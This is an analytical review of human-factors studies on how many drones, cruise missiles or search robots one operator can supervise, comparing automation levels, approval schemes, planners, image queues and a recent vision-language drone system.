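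Management by exception also covered different decisions in the two studies. In the scheduling study, it applied only to arming and firing, and the software followed fixed rules that required the drone to be at the assigned target within the permitted time. These rules gave the wrong result mainly when headquarters had changed the target list. Ruff and colleagues deliberately varied the accuracy of their software and, as Cummings and Mitchell point out, did not separate the automation of flying, navigation and mission decisions. When software is often wrong, an operator has more reason to inspect every proposal, and management by consent gives the operator a chance to do so.

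The pace of the mission probably also mattered. If two drones reach their targets at the same time and each has 20 seconds to fire, the operator may take so long to approve one attack that the other misses its deadline. Automatic firing removes that conflict. In a slower mission, the operator can approve both and loses little by doing so.

Management by exception therefore seems most useful when reliable rules can settle a decision and there is little time to make it. Management by consent seems most useful when proposals are often wrong and the operator has time to examine them. The two studies fit this account, but neither tested it by varying both accuracy and pace. The account also leaves out how serious a mistake would be. Cummings and Mitchell advise against management by exception for releasing weapons, even if it raises average performance, and consider it more suitable for reconnaissance.

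Slowing the mission down is another way to relieve an operator. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and Russell in which the system reduced a drone's speed when physiological signals showed that its operator was overloaded. The operators hit more targets and missed fewer weapon release points. But a slower drone may arrive too late for a coordinated attack, so slowing down works only when the timing is flexible.

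### When approval becomes automatic

Requiring the operator's consent protects against the software's mistakes only if the operator examines each proposal. *The Evolution of a Distributed Command and Control Architecture for Semi-Autonomous Air Vehicle Operations* (Dunlap, 2006) describes tests of a system in which combat drones proposed their own targets and routes. The operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. The tests used four, six and eight drones in increasingly complex surroundings.

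Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that in one of Dunlap's experiments, operators began accepting proposals automatically because the proposals were usually correct. With higher automation, the drones struck more objects that were not targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones. The reviewers do not give the size of the increase or say that automatic acceptance was the reason for the limit, so the limit does not directly measure how many drones an operator can supervise before checking becomes inadequate.

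Still, the experiment shows why the number of drones an operator appears to control can be misleading. Suppose each drone makes ten attack proposals an hour, and a proper check takes a minute. An operator with 45 usable minutes an hour can check the proposals of four drones. If the operator only glances at each proposal for 15 seconds, they can cover 18 drones in the same time. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, 18 drones produce nine wrong proposals an hour, compared with two from four drones. Unless a glance catches mistakes as well as a full check does, the larger fleet will strike more of the wrong objects.

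These figures are illustrative, but they show the problem with software that is usually right. An operator who has approved 19 good proposals in a row has had no practical reward for checking them, and the twentieth looks much the same. Requiring a click does not solve this, because the operator can click without looking at the target.

### A planner that offers new plans too often

Software that plans for a whole group of vehicles burdens the operator in a different way, because it can produce plans much faster than a person can read them. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a planner called OPS-USERS that divides tasks among vehicles by a kind of auction. Each vehicle bids for a task according to how much the task would improve its own plan. The vehicles exchange bids, the highest bidder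 gets the task, and the process repeats until no two vehicles have the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second.

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, describes a version with two search drones, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The planner proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or modify. The operator also chose areas to search, and only the operator could identify targets or approve a weapon launch. The operator therefore still had important judgments to make, even though routes and task assignments were automated.

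Cummings and colleagues found that people guiding the planner improved the system's performance by up to 50 percent, although they did not significantly improve tasks that depended on fast, precise calculation. The planner could look only a short way ahead when searching for targets, for instance, and a person could direct vehicles to distant areas that it would otherwise have neglected. Removing the operator to save attention would lose that benefit, so it matters how often the planner prompts the operator for help.

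Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of replanning in a simulation with a planner of this type. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and ultimately worsen overall performance, partly because operators and the planner disagreed about when a new plan was worth considering. Operators who ignored the planner's prompts and imposed rapid replans increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and did better, while those with negative attitudes towards drones did worse. These correlations do not show that gaming experience or a change of attitude would improve an operator's results.

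An automated planner takes up attention because the operator has to compare each new plan with the old one. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a plan and decide whether to accept it. One plan every five minutes would take four minutes an hour, while one every minute would take 20. If the operator has 45 usable minutes an hour, that leaves 41 in the first case and 25 in the second. If each vehicle needs five minutes of judgment an hour and no handling, the largest fleet the operator can supervise falls from 8.2 vehicles to five. Each new plan may have slightly better routes, but the operator has less time to identify targets.

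Operators may also take longer to understand a plan than one would expect from the display. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study by Roth and colleagues in which people understood what an automated plan would do but not why the software had chosen it. They could not judge how good the plan was or predict what would happen if they changed it. An operator in that position can either trust the plan or spend time working out why the software chose it.

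Sometimes the operator's goals differ from the planner's. Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people prepared drone missions with the help of a planner. The plans that scored best on target value and mission time came from an interface that did not let people change the planner's priorities. But participants said afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as risk, so some lower-scoring plans may have been closer to what they wanted.

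Clare and colleagues let operators adjust the planner's goals during the mission. In one version, operators could choose only one goal at a time, and in another, they could choose any combination of equally weighted goals. Being able to combine goals gave operators better situation awareness and more spare attention, and they had to change the settings less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly. The fleet stayed at four vehicles, so the experiment does not show whether operators had enough spare attention to supervise a fifth.

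## Nine studies compared: four or five aircraft, then eight to twelve missiles

Experiments with one, two or four drones can show how a particular aid changes an operator's work, but none covers the full range of automation, from hand steering to vehicles that navigate on their own. In 2007, Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and Mitchell tried to cover that range by comparing results from different laboratories in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. For each study, they took the largest number of vehicles that one operator had controlled effectively and estimated how much automation that operator had. All the studies used simulators.

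They rated the automation separately for motion control, navigation and mission management, on a scale that condenses Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels into six.

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| I | Gives no help |
| II | Offers a complete set of options |
| III | Offers a selection of options |
| IV | Suggests one action and carries it out if the operator approves (management by consent) |
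| V | Announces one action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time (management by exception) |
| VI | Decides and acts without the operator |

The comparison has nine rows but covers only seven research projects, because three rows come from the Illinois drone experiment that Dixon and colleagues published in 2005. Ruff's work on consent and exception, Dunlap's combat drones and the simulated attack on air defences account for one row each. The other three rows concern different kinds of vehicle. Cummings and Guerlain studied Tomahawk cruise missiles. Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues (2006) considered wide area search munitions, which search an area from the air for targets and then strike them. Hilburn and colleagues (1997) studied air traffic controllers, who also must divide their attention among many aircraft.

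| Study | Motion control | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, steering by hand | VI | I | I | 1 |
| Dixon and colleagues, autopilot | VI | IV | I | 2 |
| Dixon and colleagues, audio alerts | VI | I | IV | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues, drones | VI | IV–V | IV | 4 |
| Dunlap, combat drones | VI | IV | IV | 4 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, attack on air defences | VI | IV | III–IV | 5 |
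| Lewis and colleagues, search munitions | VI | VI | IV–V | 8 |
| Cummings and Guerlain, Tomahawk missiles | VI | VI | IV | 12 |
| Hilburn and colleagues, air traffic control | VI | V | Not applicable | 11 |

Operators can control more vehicles when navigation is more automated. Operators with no help on routes controlled one or two vehicles, and those whose software mostly needed their approval to act controlled two to five. With navigation at level V or VI, the figures are 8, 11 and 12. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues explain that operators who have to attend to local navigation don't have enough attention left for the mission.

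They also noticed that the results cluster. With some automated help on routes and roughly management by consent in the mission loop, one operator can supervise four or five vehicles. The number rises to between eight and twelve in other studies, which they attribute to management by exception in either the navigation or the mission loop. A designer could conclude that an autopilot adds a second drone, route planning raises the number to four or five, and software that acts without waiting for approval raises it to about a dozen. The evidence for that last increase depends heavily on the Tomahawk study.

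### Redirecting a Tomahawk in flight

A Tomahawk can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. Nobody could redirect the older versions after launch, but the Navy can send the Tactical Tomahawk to a new target in flight. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, a paper on designing software for redirecting the missiles, points out that the upgrade required a system of human control where none had existed. Engineers gradually automated the work of drone pilots, whereas the Tomahawk already flew itself when the Navy added an operator.

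*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the simulator and the 42 participants, all from the Navy. Their main job was to watch the missiles and redirect them when the situation changed, following rules of engagement and orders from superiors. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, along with each missile's launch time, time of impact and remaining fuel. The other had a "decision matrix" listing the missiles an operator could still redirect and the options for each.

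To redirect a missile, the operator had to choose one that had enough fuel to reach the new target and could get there in time. Redirecting it could leave its original target with fewer missiles than required. The matrix put this information in one place, but the operator still had to decide which missile to send.

Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain found that with 16, performance on three measures and situation awareness both fell significantly. They also found that being busy more than 70 percent of the time was a good sign of overload. The 12 in the comparison is the largest fleet tested before the drop in performance, so the limit could be anywhere from 12 to 15. Cummings and Guerlain saw a similar pattern in air traffic control, where controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

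The participants also had to answer questions in a chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. The researchers used answer speed to measure spare attention and accuracy to measure situation awareness. Participants took longer to answer when they were redirecting missiles, when there were more missiles, and when the scenario was more complex.

Many participants answered the questions before dealing with urgent retargeting, although their instructors had repeatedly told them that chat was the least important task. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still responding to a message ten seconds after the simulator announced a retargeting problem. Chatty people scored lower overall, though she calls the correlation moderate (–0.29) and the analysis exploratory. Removing the chat window might have let people manage more missiles, but it would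 have made the test less realistic, since chat was a primary means of communication between Navy ships during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The evidence on situation awareness is less consistent. In 2004, Cummings reported no significant difference in awareness between levels of workload. She suggested that the questions might not have been sensitive enough, or that the chat window might have caused some people to lose track of the missiles. Her later analysis with Guerlain found worse awareness at 16 missiles. The fall in performance is therefore firmer evidence of a limit than the fall in awareness.

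Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested 42 students at the University of Virginia, some with the decision matrix and some without, also using 8, 12 or 16 missiles. The matrix proved useful, but the experiment did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. Students may approach the task differently from Navy personnel. If the limit depends on who is tested, it does not depend only on the missile's autonomy.

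### Why a missile needs almost no handling

A Tomahawk operator has very few handling tasks because the missile flies its own route and never returns to base, lands or refuels. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues add that a fast, one-way vehicle leaves little time or fuel for anything beyond setting its goal.

Ignoring a missile also matters less than ignoring a drone. If the operator does nothing, the missile continues to its assigned target. In the air-defence simulation, a drone that reached its target could circle there until the operator remembered to fire, unless the software fired automatically. An operator can think about one missile for several minutes while the other 11 continue toward their targets, and the main risk is missing a chance to use one of them better.

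The operator's decisions also differ. A drone with a camera keeps sending pictures that somebody has to examine, so each extra drone can add its own stream of decisions. In the Tomahawk simulation, a decision arose when circumstances changed, and one decision could involve the whole fleet. Suppose ten new targets appear in an hour, and the operator spends a minute understanding each target and then ten seconds considering each missile for it. That takes about 23 minutes for 8 missiles, 30 minutes for 12 and 37 minutes for 16, so doubling the fleet from 8 to 16 increases the work by only 57 percent.

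These illustrative figures also suggest why a large fleet can still cause trouble. Even 37 minutes would fit within the hour's 45 usable minutes, but each decision now takes 220 seconds instead of 140. By the time the operator has compared the options, a missile that could have reached the target at the start may no longer have enough fuel. In this situation, a matrix that removes unsuitable missiles would help more than a better autopilot.

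The Navy did put this kind of control into service. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, lists in-flight redirection as a feature of the Block IV Tomahawk. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (October 2015) reported a live test in which a missile launched from the destroyer USS Gridley took a reconnaissance photograph and then changed targets. According to Microwave Journal, the missile circled until controllers in Bahrain sent it to a new aim point on an island off California.

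The Navy and Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer, wanted the test to show that controllers at several headquarters could redirect multiple missiles at once, so it doesn't show how many missiles one controller can manage. Circling also makes missiles harder to supervise, because each one burns fuel while it waits for an order, and if several wait at once, the operator again has a queue of decisions to make.

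### What a fifth attack drone costs

The attack on air defences is a better guide to drones that need frequent decisions. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and Crandall, 2007) uses a model that relates an operator's performance to the mission's costs and complexity. This is better than asking only how many drones a person can keep busy, because a busy fleet may still miss its targets.

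The model counts fuel, missed targets and delays caused by inefficient human decisions. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues explain that it combines experiments on people with simulated annealing, a search method that tries many changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution. The results include cost curves for a theoretically perfect operator and for a realistic one, who loses time to poor decisions, communication problems and mental overload. The model predicts that performance is best with two to four drones and significantly worse beyond about five.

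The best number of drones can be lower than the largest number an operator can manage. Suppose each drone costs 10 units to fly. Missed targets cost 120 units divided by the number of drones. Delays cost 1 unit multiplied by the square of that number, because each drone adds work and also makes every other drone wait longer.

| Drones | Fuel | Missed targets | Delays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
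| 1 | 10 | 120 | 1 | 131 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 4 | 84 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 9 | 79 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 16 | 86 |
| 5 | 50 | 24 | 25 | 99 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 36 | 116 |

These numbers are invented, and the actual model is more complicated. In this example, the mission costs least with three drones, although the operator misses fewer targets with five. If each missed target costs twice as much, the mission costs least with four. As with the robots in the maze experiment, the best number depends partly on the cost of a loss.

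The underlying experiment also limits what the estimate can show. Cummings and Mitchell gave every participant four drones, so nobody actually controlled five. They calculated capacity with a version of the fan-out formula that also counts waiting:

Capacity = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

NT is the time a drone can go unattended, IT is the interaction time and WT is the waiting time. If a drone can go eight minutes unattended and needs two minutes of interaction, the formula gives five drones when there is no waiting. Two minutes of waiting reduces that to three. In the busy sessions, operators given scheduling recommendations spent so much time waiting that they did not effectively control even their four drones.

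The simulation also ran faster than real time, fitting a strike that would normally take several hours into 30 minutes. With more time between events, participants might have been able to supervise more drones. They had never operated real drones and had only 90 to 120 minutes of training, so the experiment may not predict how a trained crew would perform, even at the same speed. An estimate of about five is useful for this very busy mission, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for a slow patrol.

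### How far the nine rows can be compared

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues credit management by exception with the jump to eight or more vehicles, but fully automatic navigation fits their ratings better. They rate the Tomahawk mission loop at level IV, which is management by consent, and navigation at level VI, which works without the operator. The search munitions also had fully automatic navigation. Among the studies with eight or more vehicles, only the air traffic study had navigation at level V. Ruff's drones sometimes had level V navigation too, but their operators still supervised only four.

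The original explanation fits all three high figures if "management by exception" means "at least that much automation in one of the two loops". But that reading groups giving an operator a veto with removing a decision altogether. An operator with a veto over routes still has to notice each proposed route and judge it before time runs out, whereas a missile that plans its own route creates no such work. A designer who wants one operator to supervise twelve vehicles needs to know which of these changes raised the number.

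The figure of eight search munitions was proposed, whereas the limit of twelve missiles came from an experiment. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated a way for one person to give high-level goals to a group, and proposed that an operator could control up to eight munitions. They assumed that the munitions would, without human help, detect targets and choose the best member of the group to act, but these capabilities were not operational at the time. The proposal gives a reasonable idea of what automating judgment might achieve, but it doesn't show that operators had achieved it.

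Without that row, the jump depends on the Tomahawk study and air traffic control. A controller supervises aircraft with pilots on board who fly, watch the instruments and deal with many problems themselves. Rating motion control as fully automatic makes sense from the controller's position, since the pilots do that work, but it doesn't show that software could do it equally well. The figure of 11 may therefore be due as much to the skilled people in every aircraft as to automation.

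The evidence for the figures of four and five is also weaker than it looks. Ruff and colleagues tested no more than four drones, so they could not have found a higher limit. Dunlap tested up to eight but limited the final design to four. The figure of five in the air-defence row comes from a model. The results agree, but not all of them came from adding vehicles until operators failed.

They do not establish a plateau either. To find one, researchers would have to increase the vehicles' autonomy and see that capacity stayed about the same. The automation ratings are almost the same in all three rows, with navigation around level IV and mission management at level III or IV, so the capacities should be similar even if more autonomy would have raised them.

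Part of the difficulty is that a single one of the six levels can include kinds of help that leave the operator with very different amounts of work. Level IV covers both the scheduling recommendations for four attack drones, which only suggested an action, and Ruff's management by consent, which also carried out the action after the operator approved it.

The audio alerts in the Illinois experiment are even harder to classify. Pilots heard that a system had failed and what instructions to follow, but the alerts didn't propose an action and wait for approval. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe system health as separate from the three main control loops, yet they rate the alerts as level IV automation of mission management. It's also unclear why they count pilots with alerts as able to control two drones and pilots without them as able to control only one, since both groups flew two drones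 and the pilots without alerts found a larger share of the bunkers.

The studies didn't share a standard of acceptable performance, which would have settled such cases. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers generally relied on expert observation to decide whether operators were doing well enough. That can be a sound way to judge one mission, but we can't use it to compare a good performance with four drones to one with twelve missiles.

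The number of vehicles one operator can supervise depends just as much on which tasks count as "control". Porat and colleagues later concluded that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones when the task was to monitor their health. Because health monitoring was only part of the operator's job, they then ran a separate study of mission and camera work. Including the figure of 15 in the comparison would make these drones look more autonomous than Tomahawks, when the operators just had a different task.

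The comparison does not measure the gain from ending fully manual flying, because motion control has the same rating in every row. Even the pilots who steered with a joystick had software to hold speed and altitude. Every row concerns aircraft or missiles, although the paper's abstract mentions ground vehicles. Except in the air traffic study, operators supervised only one type of vehicle at a time, so the results may not apply to a mixed fleet in which each type needs different commands.

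Cummings, Bruni and colleagues concluded that operators could probably control more vehicles as automation increased, but that the number would also depend on factors such as reliability, training and the pace of the mission. They did not claim to have found a fixed maximum for each level of automation. They assigned the levels afterward, to studies designed to answer other questions, and described them as approximate.

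The data do support a connection between less handling and larger fleets. Among the four rows with level IV automation in the mission loop, capacity was two where pilots steered by hand, four in both studies where software helped with navigation, and twelve where missiles navigated by themselves. But the increase from four to twelve also reflects a change from drones that need continuing decisions to missiles that already have targets and will not return. About a dozen is a reasonable estimate for vehicles that, like these missiles, need only occasional redirection. A better autopilot alone is unlikely to let an operator supervise that many drones while still examining targets and approving attacks.

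## Search robots: separating the work of driving from the work of looking

The nine studies differed in vehicle, mission and automation, so comparing them can't show whether handling or judgment set the limit. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University separated the two. Some participants drove a team of simulated rescue robots and also searched the camera pictures for victims. Others did only the driving, which is a handling task, or only the searching, which is a judgment task.

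### Dividing one search between different people

Lewis and Sycara's *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams* describes the experiment, which had 45 paid participants, 15 in each condition. Each participant worked with teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. The robots searched a maze-like building full of desks, cabinets and bricks, which had earlier been the arena for a rescue-robot competition.

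The screen showed a small live picture from every robot, one enlarged picture, and a map that grew as the robots' lasers scanned the building. In the full task, participants drove the robots by waypoint control. When they saw a victim, they stopped the robot, worked out where it stood and which way its camera pointed, and marked the victim on the map by matching landmarks. Participants who only explored used the same controls to cover as much of the building as they could. Participants who only searched could turn the cameras and mark victims but could not control where the robots went.

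For each team size, the researchers replayed a representative set of paths from someone who had only explored. They didn't use software to plan the paths because it would have kept the robots moving and probably covered more ground than people do, since people leave a robot standing when it reaches its last waypoint. They didn't use paths recorded from the full task because those would have stopped wherever somebody had found a victim, which would have shown searchers where the victims were. Searchers could pause a robot while they marked a victim.

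Driving probably limited performance on the full task. As team size increased, performance improved no faster when operators only explored than when they did the full task, but it improved faster when they only searched.

| Condition | Area explored | Victims found | Workload reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | Highest with 8 robots | Rose from 4 robots to 8, fell from 8 to 12 | Rose with every increase in team size |
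| Exploring only | About the same as in the full task | Not part of the task | About the same as in the full task |
| Searching only | Set by the replayed paths | More than in the full task, and twice as many with 12 robots | Lower than in the full task |

Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, had already reported the same rise and fall in the full task. The two papers describe it in almost identical words and may share data, so they probably shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Both put the limit for direct control between 8 and 12 robots.

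The drop in performance from 8 robots to 12 is more surprising than a plateau would be, because an operator who can manage only 8 could park the other 4 and do no worse. The drop suggests that the extra robots took attention away from the rest, probably because operators kept switching between robots.

In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) found that operators who only drove the robots covered about the same area, and felt about as busy, as those who also searched for victims. With 12 robots, operators who only searched found twice as many victims as those who also drove. The paper concludes that navigation limited the number of robots one person could supervise and is the best candidate for automation, and that recognizing victims should be left to people.

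The doubling also gives a rough idea of how much time driving took. People who did both jobs explored roughly the same area but found half as many victims. If each extra minute of looking finds fewer victims than the one before, they had less than half as much time to look. Driving would then have taken more than half of a searcher's available time, so h would have been larger than j in the budget of operator time.

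This result applies to robots that still needed a great deal of handling, with somebody setting every waypoint as they moved through cluttered rooms. In *Using Humans as Sensors in Robotic Search*, Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2009) say only that adding robots affected the search less than it affected the driving. Searchers still marked victims less accurately as the number of robots grew, so the result does not rule out looking becoming the limit.

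### When software did the driving

The searchers in 2009 had, in effect, a human driver who required no effort from them. The group's next experiment replaced that driver with software. Sixty pairs of people each ran 24 robots, either by waypoint control or with an automatic path planner. Half of the pairs divided the robots, 12 to each person, and the other half shared all 24.

In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien analyse the 30 pairs who shared their robots for 25 minutes. The planner estimated how much unmapped space each possible destination would reveal and avoided places where another robot was already going. It used only the laser map, so it could not choose a route for its better view, as a person could.

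| Average per pair | Waypoint control | Automatic paths |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Times a victim left a camera's view unmarked | 43.1 | 69.7 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim (seconds) | 18.6 | 31.4 |
| Error in marking a victim's position (metres) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Operators found 29 percent more victims when they didn't have to drive the robots. Much of the gain came from robots that would otherwise have stood still. Under waypoint control, each pair of operators gave about eight robots, on average, only one set of waypoints and gave about four others none, so roughly half of the pair's 24 robots contributed little.

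Wang and colleagues attribute the extra victims to the larger area that the automatic robots explored, because the number found per square metre did not differ significantly. They report areas of 639 square metres for waypoint control and 730 for automatic paths, but 730 is probably a misprint for 790, since 790 fits both their statistical test and their figure for victims per square metre, and 730 fits neither. The increase in area would then be 24 percent rather than 14, which would account for most of the extra victims.

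With automatic paths, the pairs who divided their robots instead found 22 percent more victims per unit of area explored. Lewis and Sycara report no significant difference in the area explored across all 60 pairs. So automation sometimes helped by moving idle robots and sometimes by letting people search more thoroughly, and the experiment does not show which effect matters more.

Once software did the driving, the operators' ability to look for victims became a more obvious constraint. Under waypoint control, victims passed out of a camera's view unmarked about 3.5 times for every victim that a pair of operators marked. With automatic paths, this happened 4.4 times. Several robots could pass the same victim, so these figures do not give the share of victims who were never marked. But they show that the robots were supplying pictures faster than two people could check them.

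The workload results show the same pattern. Searchers in the 2009 experiment reported a much lower workload than people who also drove, but in *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning*, Scerri, Velagapudi and colleagues (2010) found no significant reduction with 24 robots. One possible reason is that the replayed paths of 2009 included the pauses that human drivers had left at waypoints, whereas the 2010 planner kept the robots moving almost continuously. The 2009 searchers may therefore have had an easier job than they would have had with real automation.

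Automatic paths had a mixed effect on situation awareness. Operators who set the waypoints themselves marked a victim sooner after selecting a robot, presumably because they already knew where the robot was. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) therefore warn in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* that automatic paths may weaken awareness. But when Lewis and Sycara measured from the moment a victim first appeared on screen, operators with automatic paths were faster. Lewis and Sycara suggest that operators freed from planning routes spent less time on the map and more on the pictures.

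That would explain why these operators noticed victims sooner but then took longer to locate them, though not why they marked the positions more accurately. Earlier research had suggested they would be less accurate, since people who steer through a place tend to learn its layout faster than people who only watch. Perhaps operators with automatic paths had more time to mark each position carefully.

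Pairs who shared all 24 robots later deleted nearly half of their marks, compared with about 16 percent for people with their own robots. Among these pairs, those who watched the whole fleet together found more victims than those who split it between them, but also let more victims pass unmarked. The pairs chose their own strategies, so more capable or more cooperative people may have chosen to work together.

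Each person had the equivalent of 12 robots, whether or not software did the driving. The experiment measured how much more a fleet of that size could achieve when software drove, but did not show whether one person could supervise 15 or 20.

### Deciding which robot to help

Automatic paths did not remove every handling task, since a robot could still get stuck in a corner, but this hardly mattered in the 24-robot experiment. Wang and colleagues had expected robots in the cluttered building to need help often, but the automatic robots explored as large an area without it.

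In other experiments, the group studied how to handle such calls. Sycara and Lewis report in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* that people performed better when the robots announced that they needed help. Showing only one request at a time, in order of arrival, worked less well than showing the whole list. Every fault took equally long to fix, so the order of repair should not have mattered. Performance probably suffered because the operator could no longer choose which robot to help.

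The researchers then introduced four kinds of fault with different repair times and tried showing the quickest repair first. Operators made fewer false marks with this order than when requests appeared in order of arrival. They also seemed to mark victims faster and rescue more robots, though both differences were borderline. They missed fewer victims than operators who saw the whole list. Ordering repairs well can leave operators more attention for the pictures, although a robot that needs a long repair may wait a long time.

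### Replacing live video with selected pictures

A person watching 12 live pictures can miss a victim by looking at the wrong picture for a few seconds. The group therefore tried storing pictures so that operators could search them at their own pace.

In their early attempt, the operator still drove the robots, but each robot photographed a panorama of its surroundings at the end of a route. The operator opened these panoramas from the map whenever there was time. Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues tested this with four robots in *Potential scaling effects for asynchronous video in multirobot search* (2008) and found that people searched somewhat better with live video. However, the panoramas reduced the need to switch between robots, so the researchers expected them to be more useful in larger teams.

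In *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2009), people with 4, 8 or 12 robots found as many victims with static panoramas as with live video, but they still located victims more accurately with live video. An operator with live video could drive closer to a victim before judging the distance. Operators using panoramas also still had to drive the robots, which was the part of the job that had limited people in the full task.

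Wang, Kolling and colleagues, in *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams*, combined stored pictures with robots that explored by themselves. Their software saved every video frame with the robot's position and a laser scan. It ranked the frames by how much floor each showed that the operator had not yet seen. This "image queue" removed most of the repetition. After 15 minutes of exploration, the ten best pictures covered 70 percent of the area the robots had seen, and the best hundred covered 90 percent.

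Thirty-two people each supervised 12 robots for 15 minutes with live video and for 15 minutes with the queue. The building had 100 victims and was too large for anyone to finish searching.

| Average per session | Live video | Image queue |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Victims who appeared on camera but went unmarked | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| False marks | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Times the operator took manual control of a robot | 21.2 | 5.0 |

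The difference in victims found was not significant. People made fewer errors with the queue and reported less workload, mainly because they felt less hurried. They also took manual control far less often. An operator who saw a victim on live video had to stop the robot before the view changed, which was unnecessary with a stored picture.

The fall in missed victims overstates the improvement, because the robots also passed fewer victims when operators used the queue. The number of victims who appeared on camera, counting both those found and those missed, was 18.4 with live video and 16.0 with the queue. The share that operators found rose from 49 percent to 53 percent. The robots may have passed fewer victims because operators who left them alone did not steer them towards promising places.

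Still, the queue makes the operator's work depend on where the robots are, not only on how many there are. Sycara and Lewis classify identifying victims as work that grows in proportion to the number of robots. That is true of live video, where each robot adds another feed to watch. With a queue, a second robot adds almost no new pictures if it is in the same room as the first, but as many as before if it is in another room.

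If an operator spends five seconds on each picture, a hundred pictures would take a little over eight minutes, which fits into 15 minutes of exploration. If twice as many robots covered twice the area in that time, the pictures would take nearly 17 minutes and the operator would fall behind. A queue saves the time people waste on repeated views, but it is still limited by how much ground one person can inspect.

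Wang and colleagues propose sharing out that work as a call centre does, with any free operator taking the next picture in the queue. This is possible because a picture, a small map and a few nearby views contain almost everything an operator needs to mark a victim. More operators could then search more ground, though the number of robots per person might not change. The approach also depends on victims staying put, because a picture from ten minutes ago is still useful for finding someone trapped under a desk but much less useful for following a moving vehicle.

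### Letting software point out the victims

A queue ranked by floor area gives a room with a victim no priority over an empty corridor. Automatic target recognition, software that estimates whether a picture contains what the operator is looking for, could put the room first. It could also let one operator supervise more robots by reducing the number of pictures a person has to judge, provided that checking the software's results takes less time than looking without it.

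Brooks, Scerri and colleagues, in *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, tested this with 30 people and 12 robots. Their software searched the pictures for the colours of the victims' clothes and skin. It ranked the pictures in the queue by P × U, where P is the estimated probability that the picture contains a victim and U is the amount of newly visible floor.

All participants used both live video and the queue. For some, the software also drew a box around each suspected victim. Colour recognition worked unrealistically well on simulated pictures, so the researchers added false boxes to 20 percent of the pictures that the software rated unlikely to show a victim.

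People found 8.7 victims with the queue and 9.0 with live video, which was not a significant difference. They missed fewer with the queue (7.2) than with live video (8.7), but the earlier queue, which had no recognition software, reduced misses by at least as much. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but there is little sign that recognition helped people find more victims.

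People who had the boxes made 53 percent more false marks than people who saw the same kind of ranked queue without them, and they reported more workload. They did not miss more victims, but they had to decide whether each box was right, much as the Illinois pilots had to check an alert that was often false.

The queue added to the confusion because the software did not track which victims the operator had already marked. It kept presenting new pictures of them, and operators sometimes marked the same victim two or three times. A better system could match its detections against the operator's marks, so the result does not rule out boxes in general. It shows that software can help by ordering the pictures an operator sees, even when showing its detections on each picture is distracting.

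### One sentence for five drones

Recent systems use vision-language models, which can answer written questions about what a picture shows. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) uses them both to plan a drone mission and to do the looking. The operator writes one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one may be on fire, and software then does nearly everything that the Pittsburgh operators had to do.

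A language model on the ground uses an old aerial map to choose up to 15 places to inspect. Ordinary software then divides them among the drones so that the longest route is as short as possible. The researchers stopped using the language model for this step after an early version changed the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. During the flight, a smaller model processes a picture every 16 metres and estimates the probability that it shows something such as flames or smoke. If the probability passes a set threshold, the operator receives the picture and its location.

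In 255 simulated missions with one to five drones, the system located the incident 244 times, or 95.7 percent. A mission counted as a success if at least one picture sent to the operator showed the incident. Three planning models, from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, did about equally well, each succeeding in 41 to 44 of 45 missions.

The operator also received many pictures that showed nothing of interest. The median mission returned 37 pictures, and the share that showed the incident varied by incident type.

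| Incident | Median share of returned pictures that showed it |
|---|---|
| Wildfire | 57% |
| Building on fire | 68% |
| Vehicle collision | 74% |
| Oil spill | 95% |

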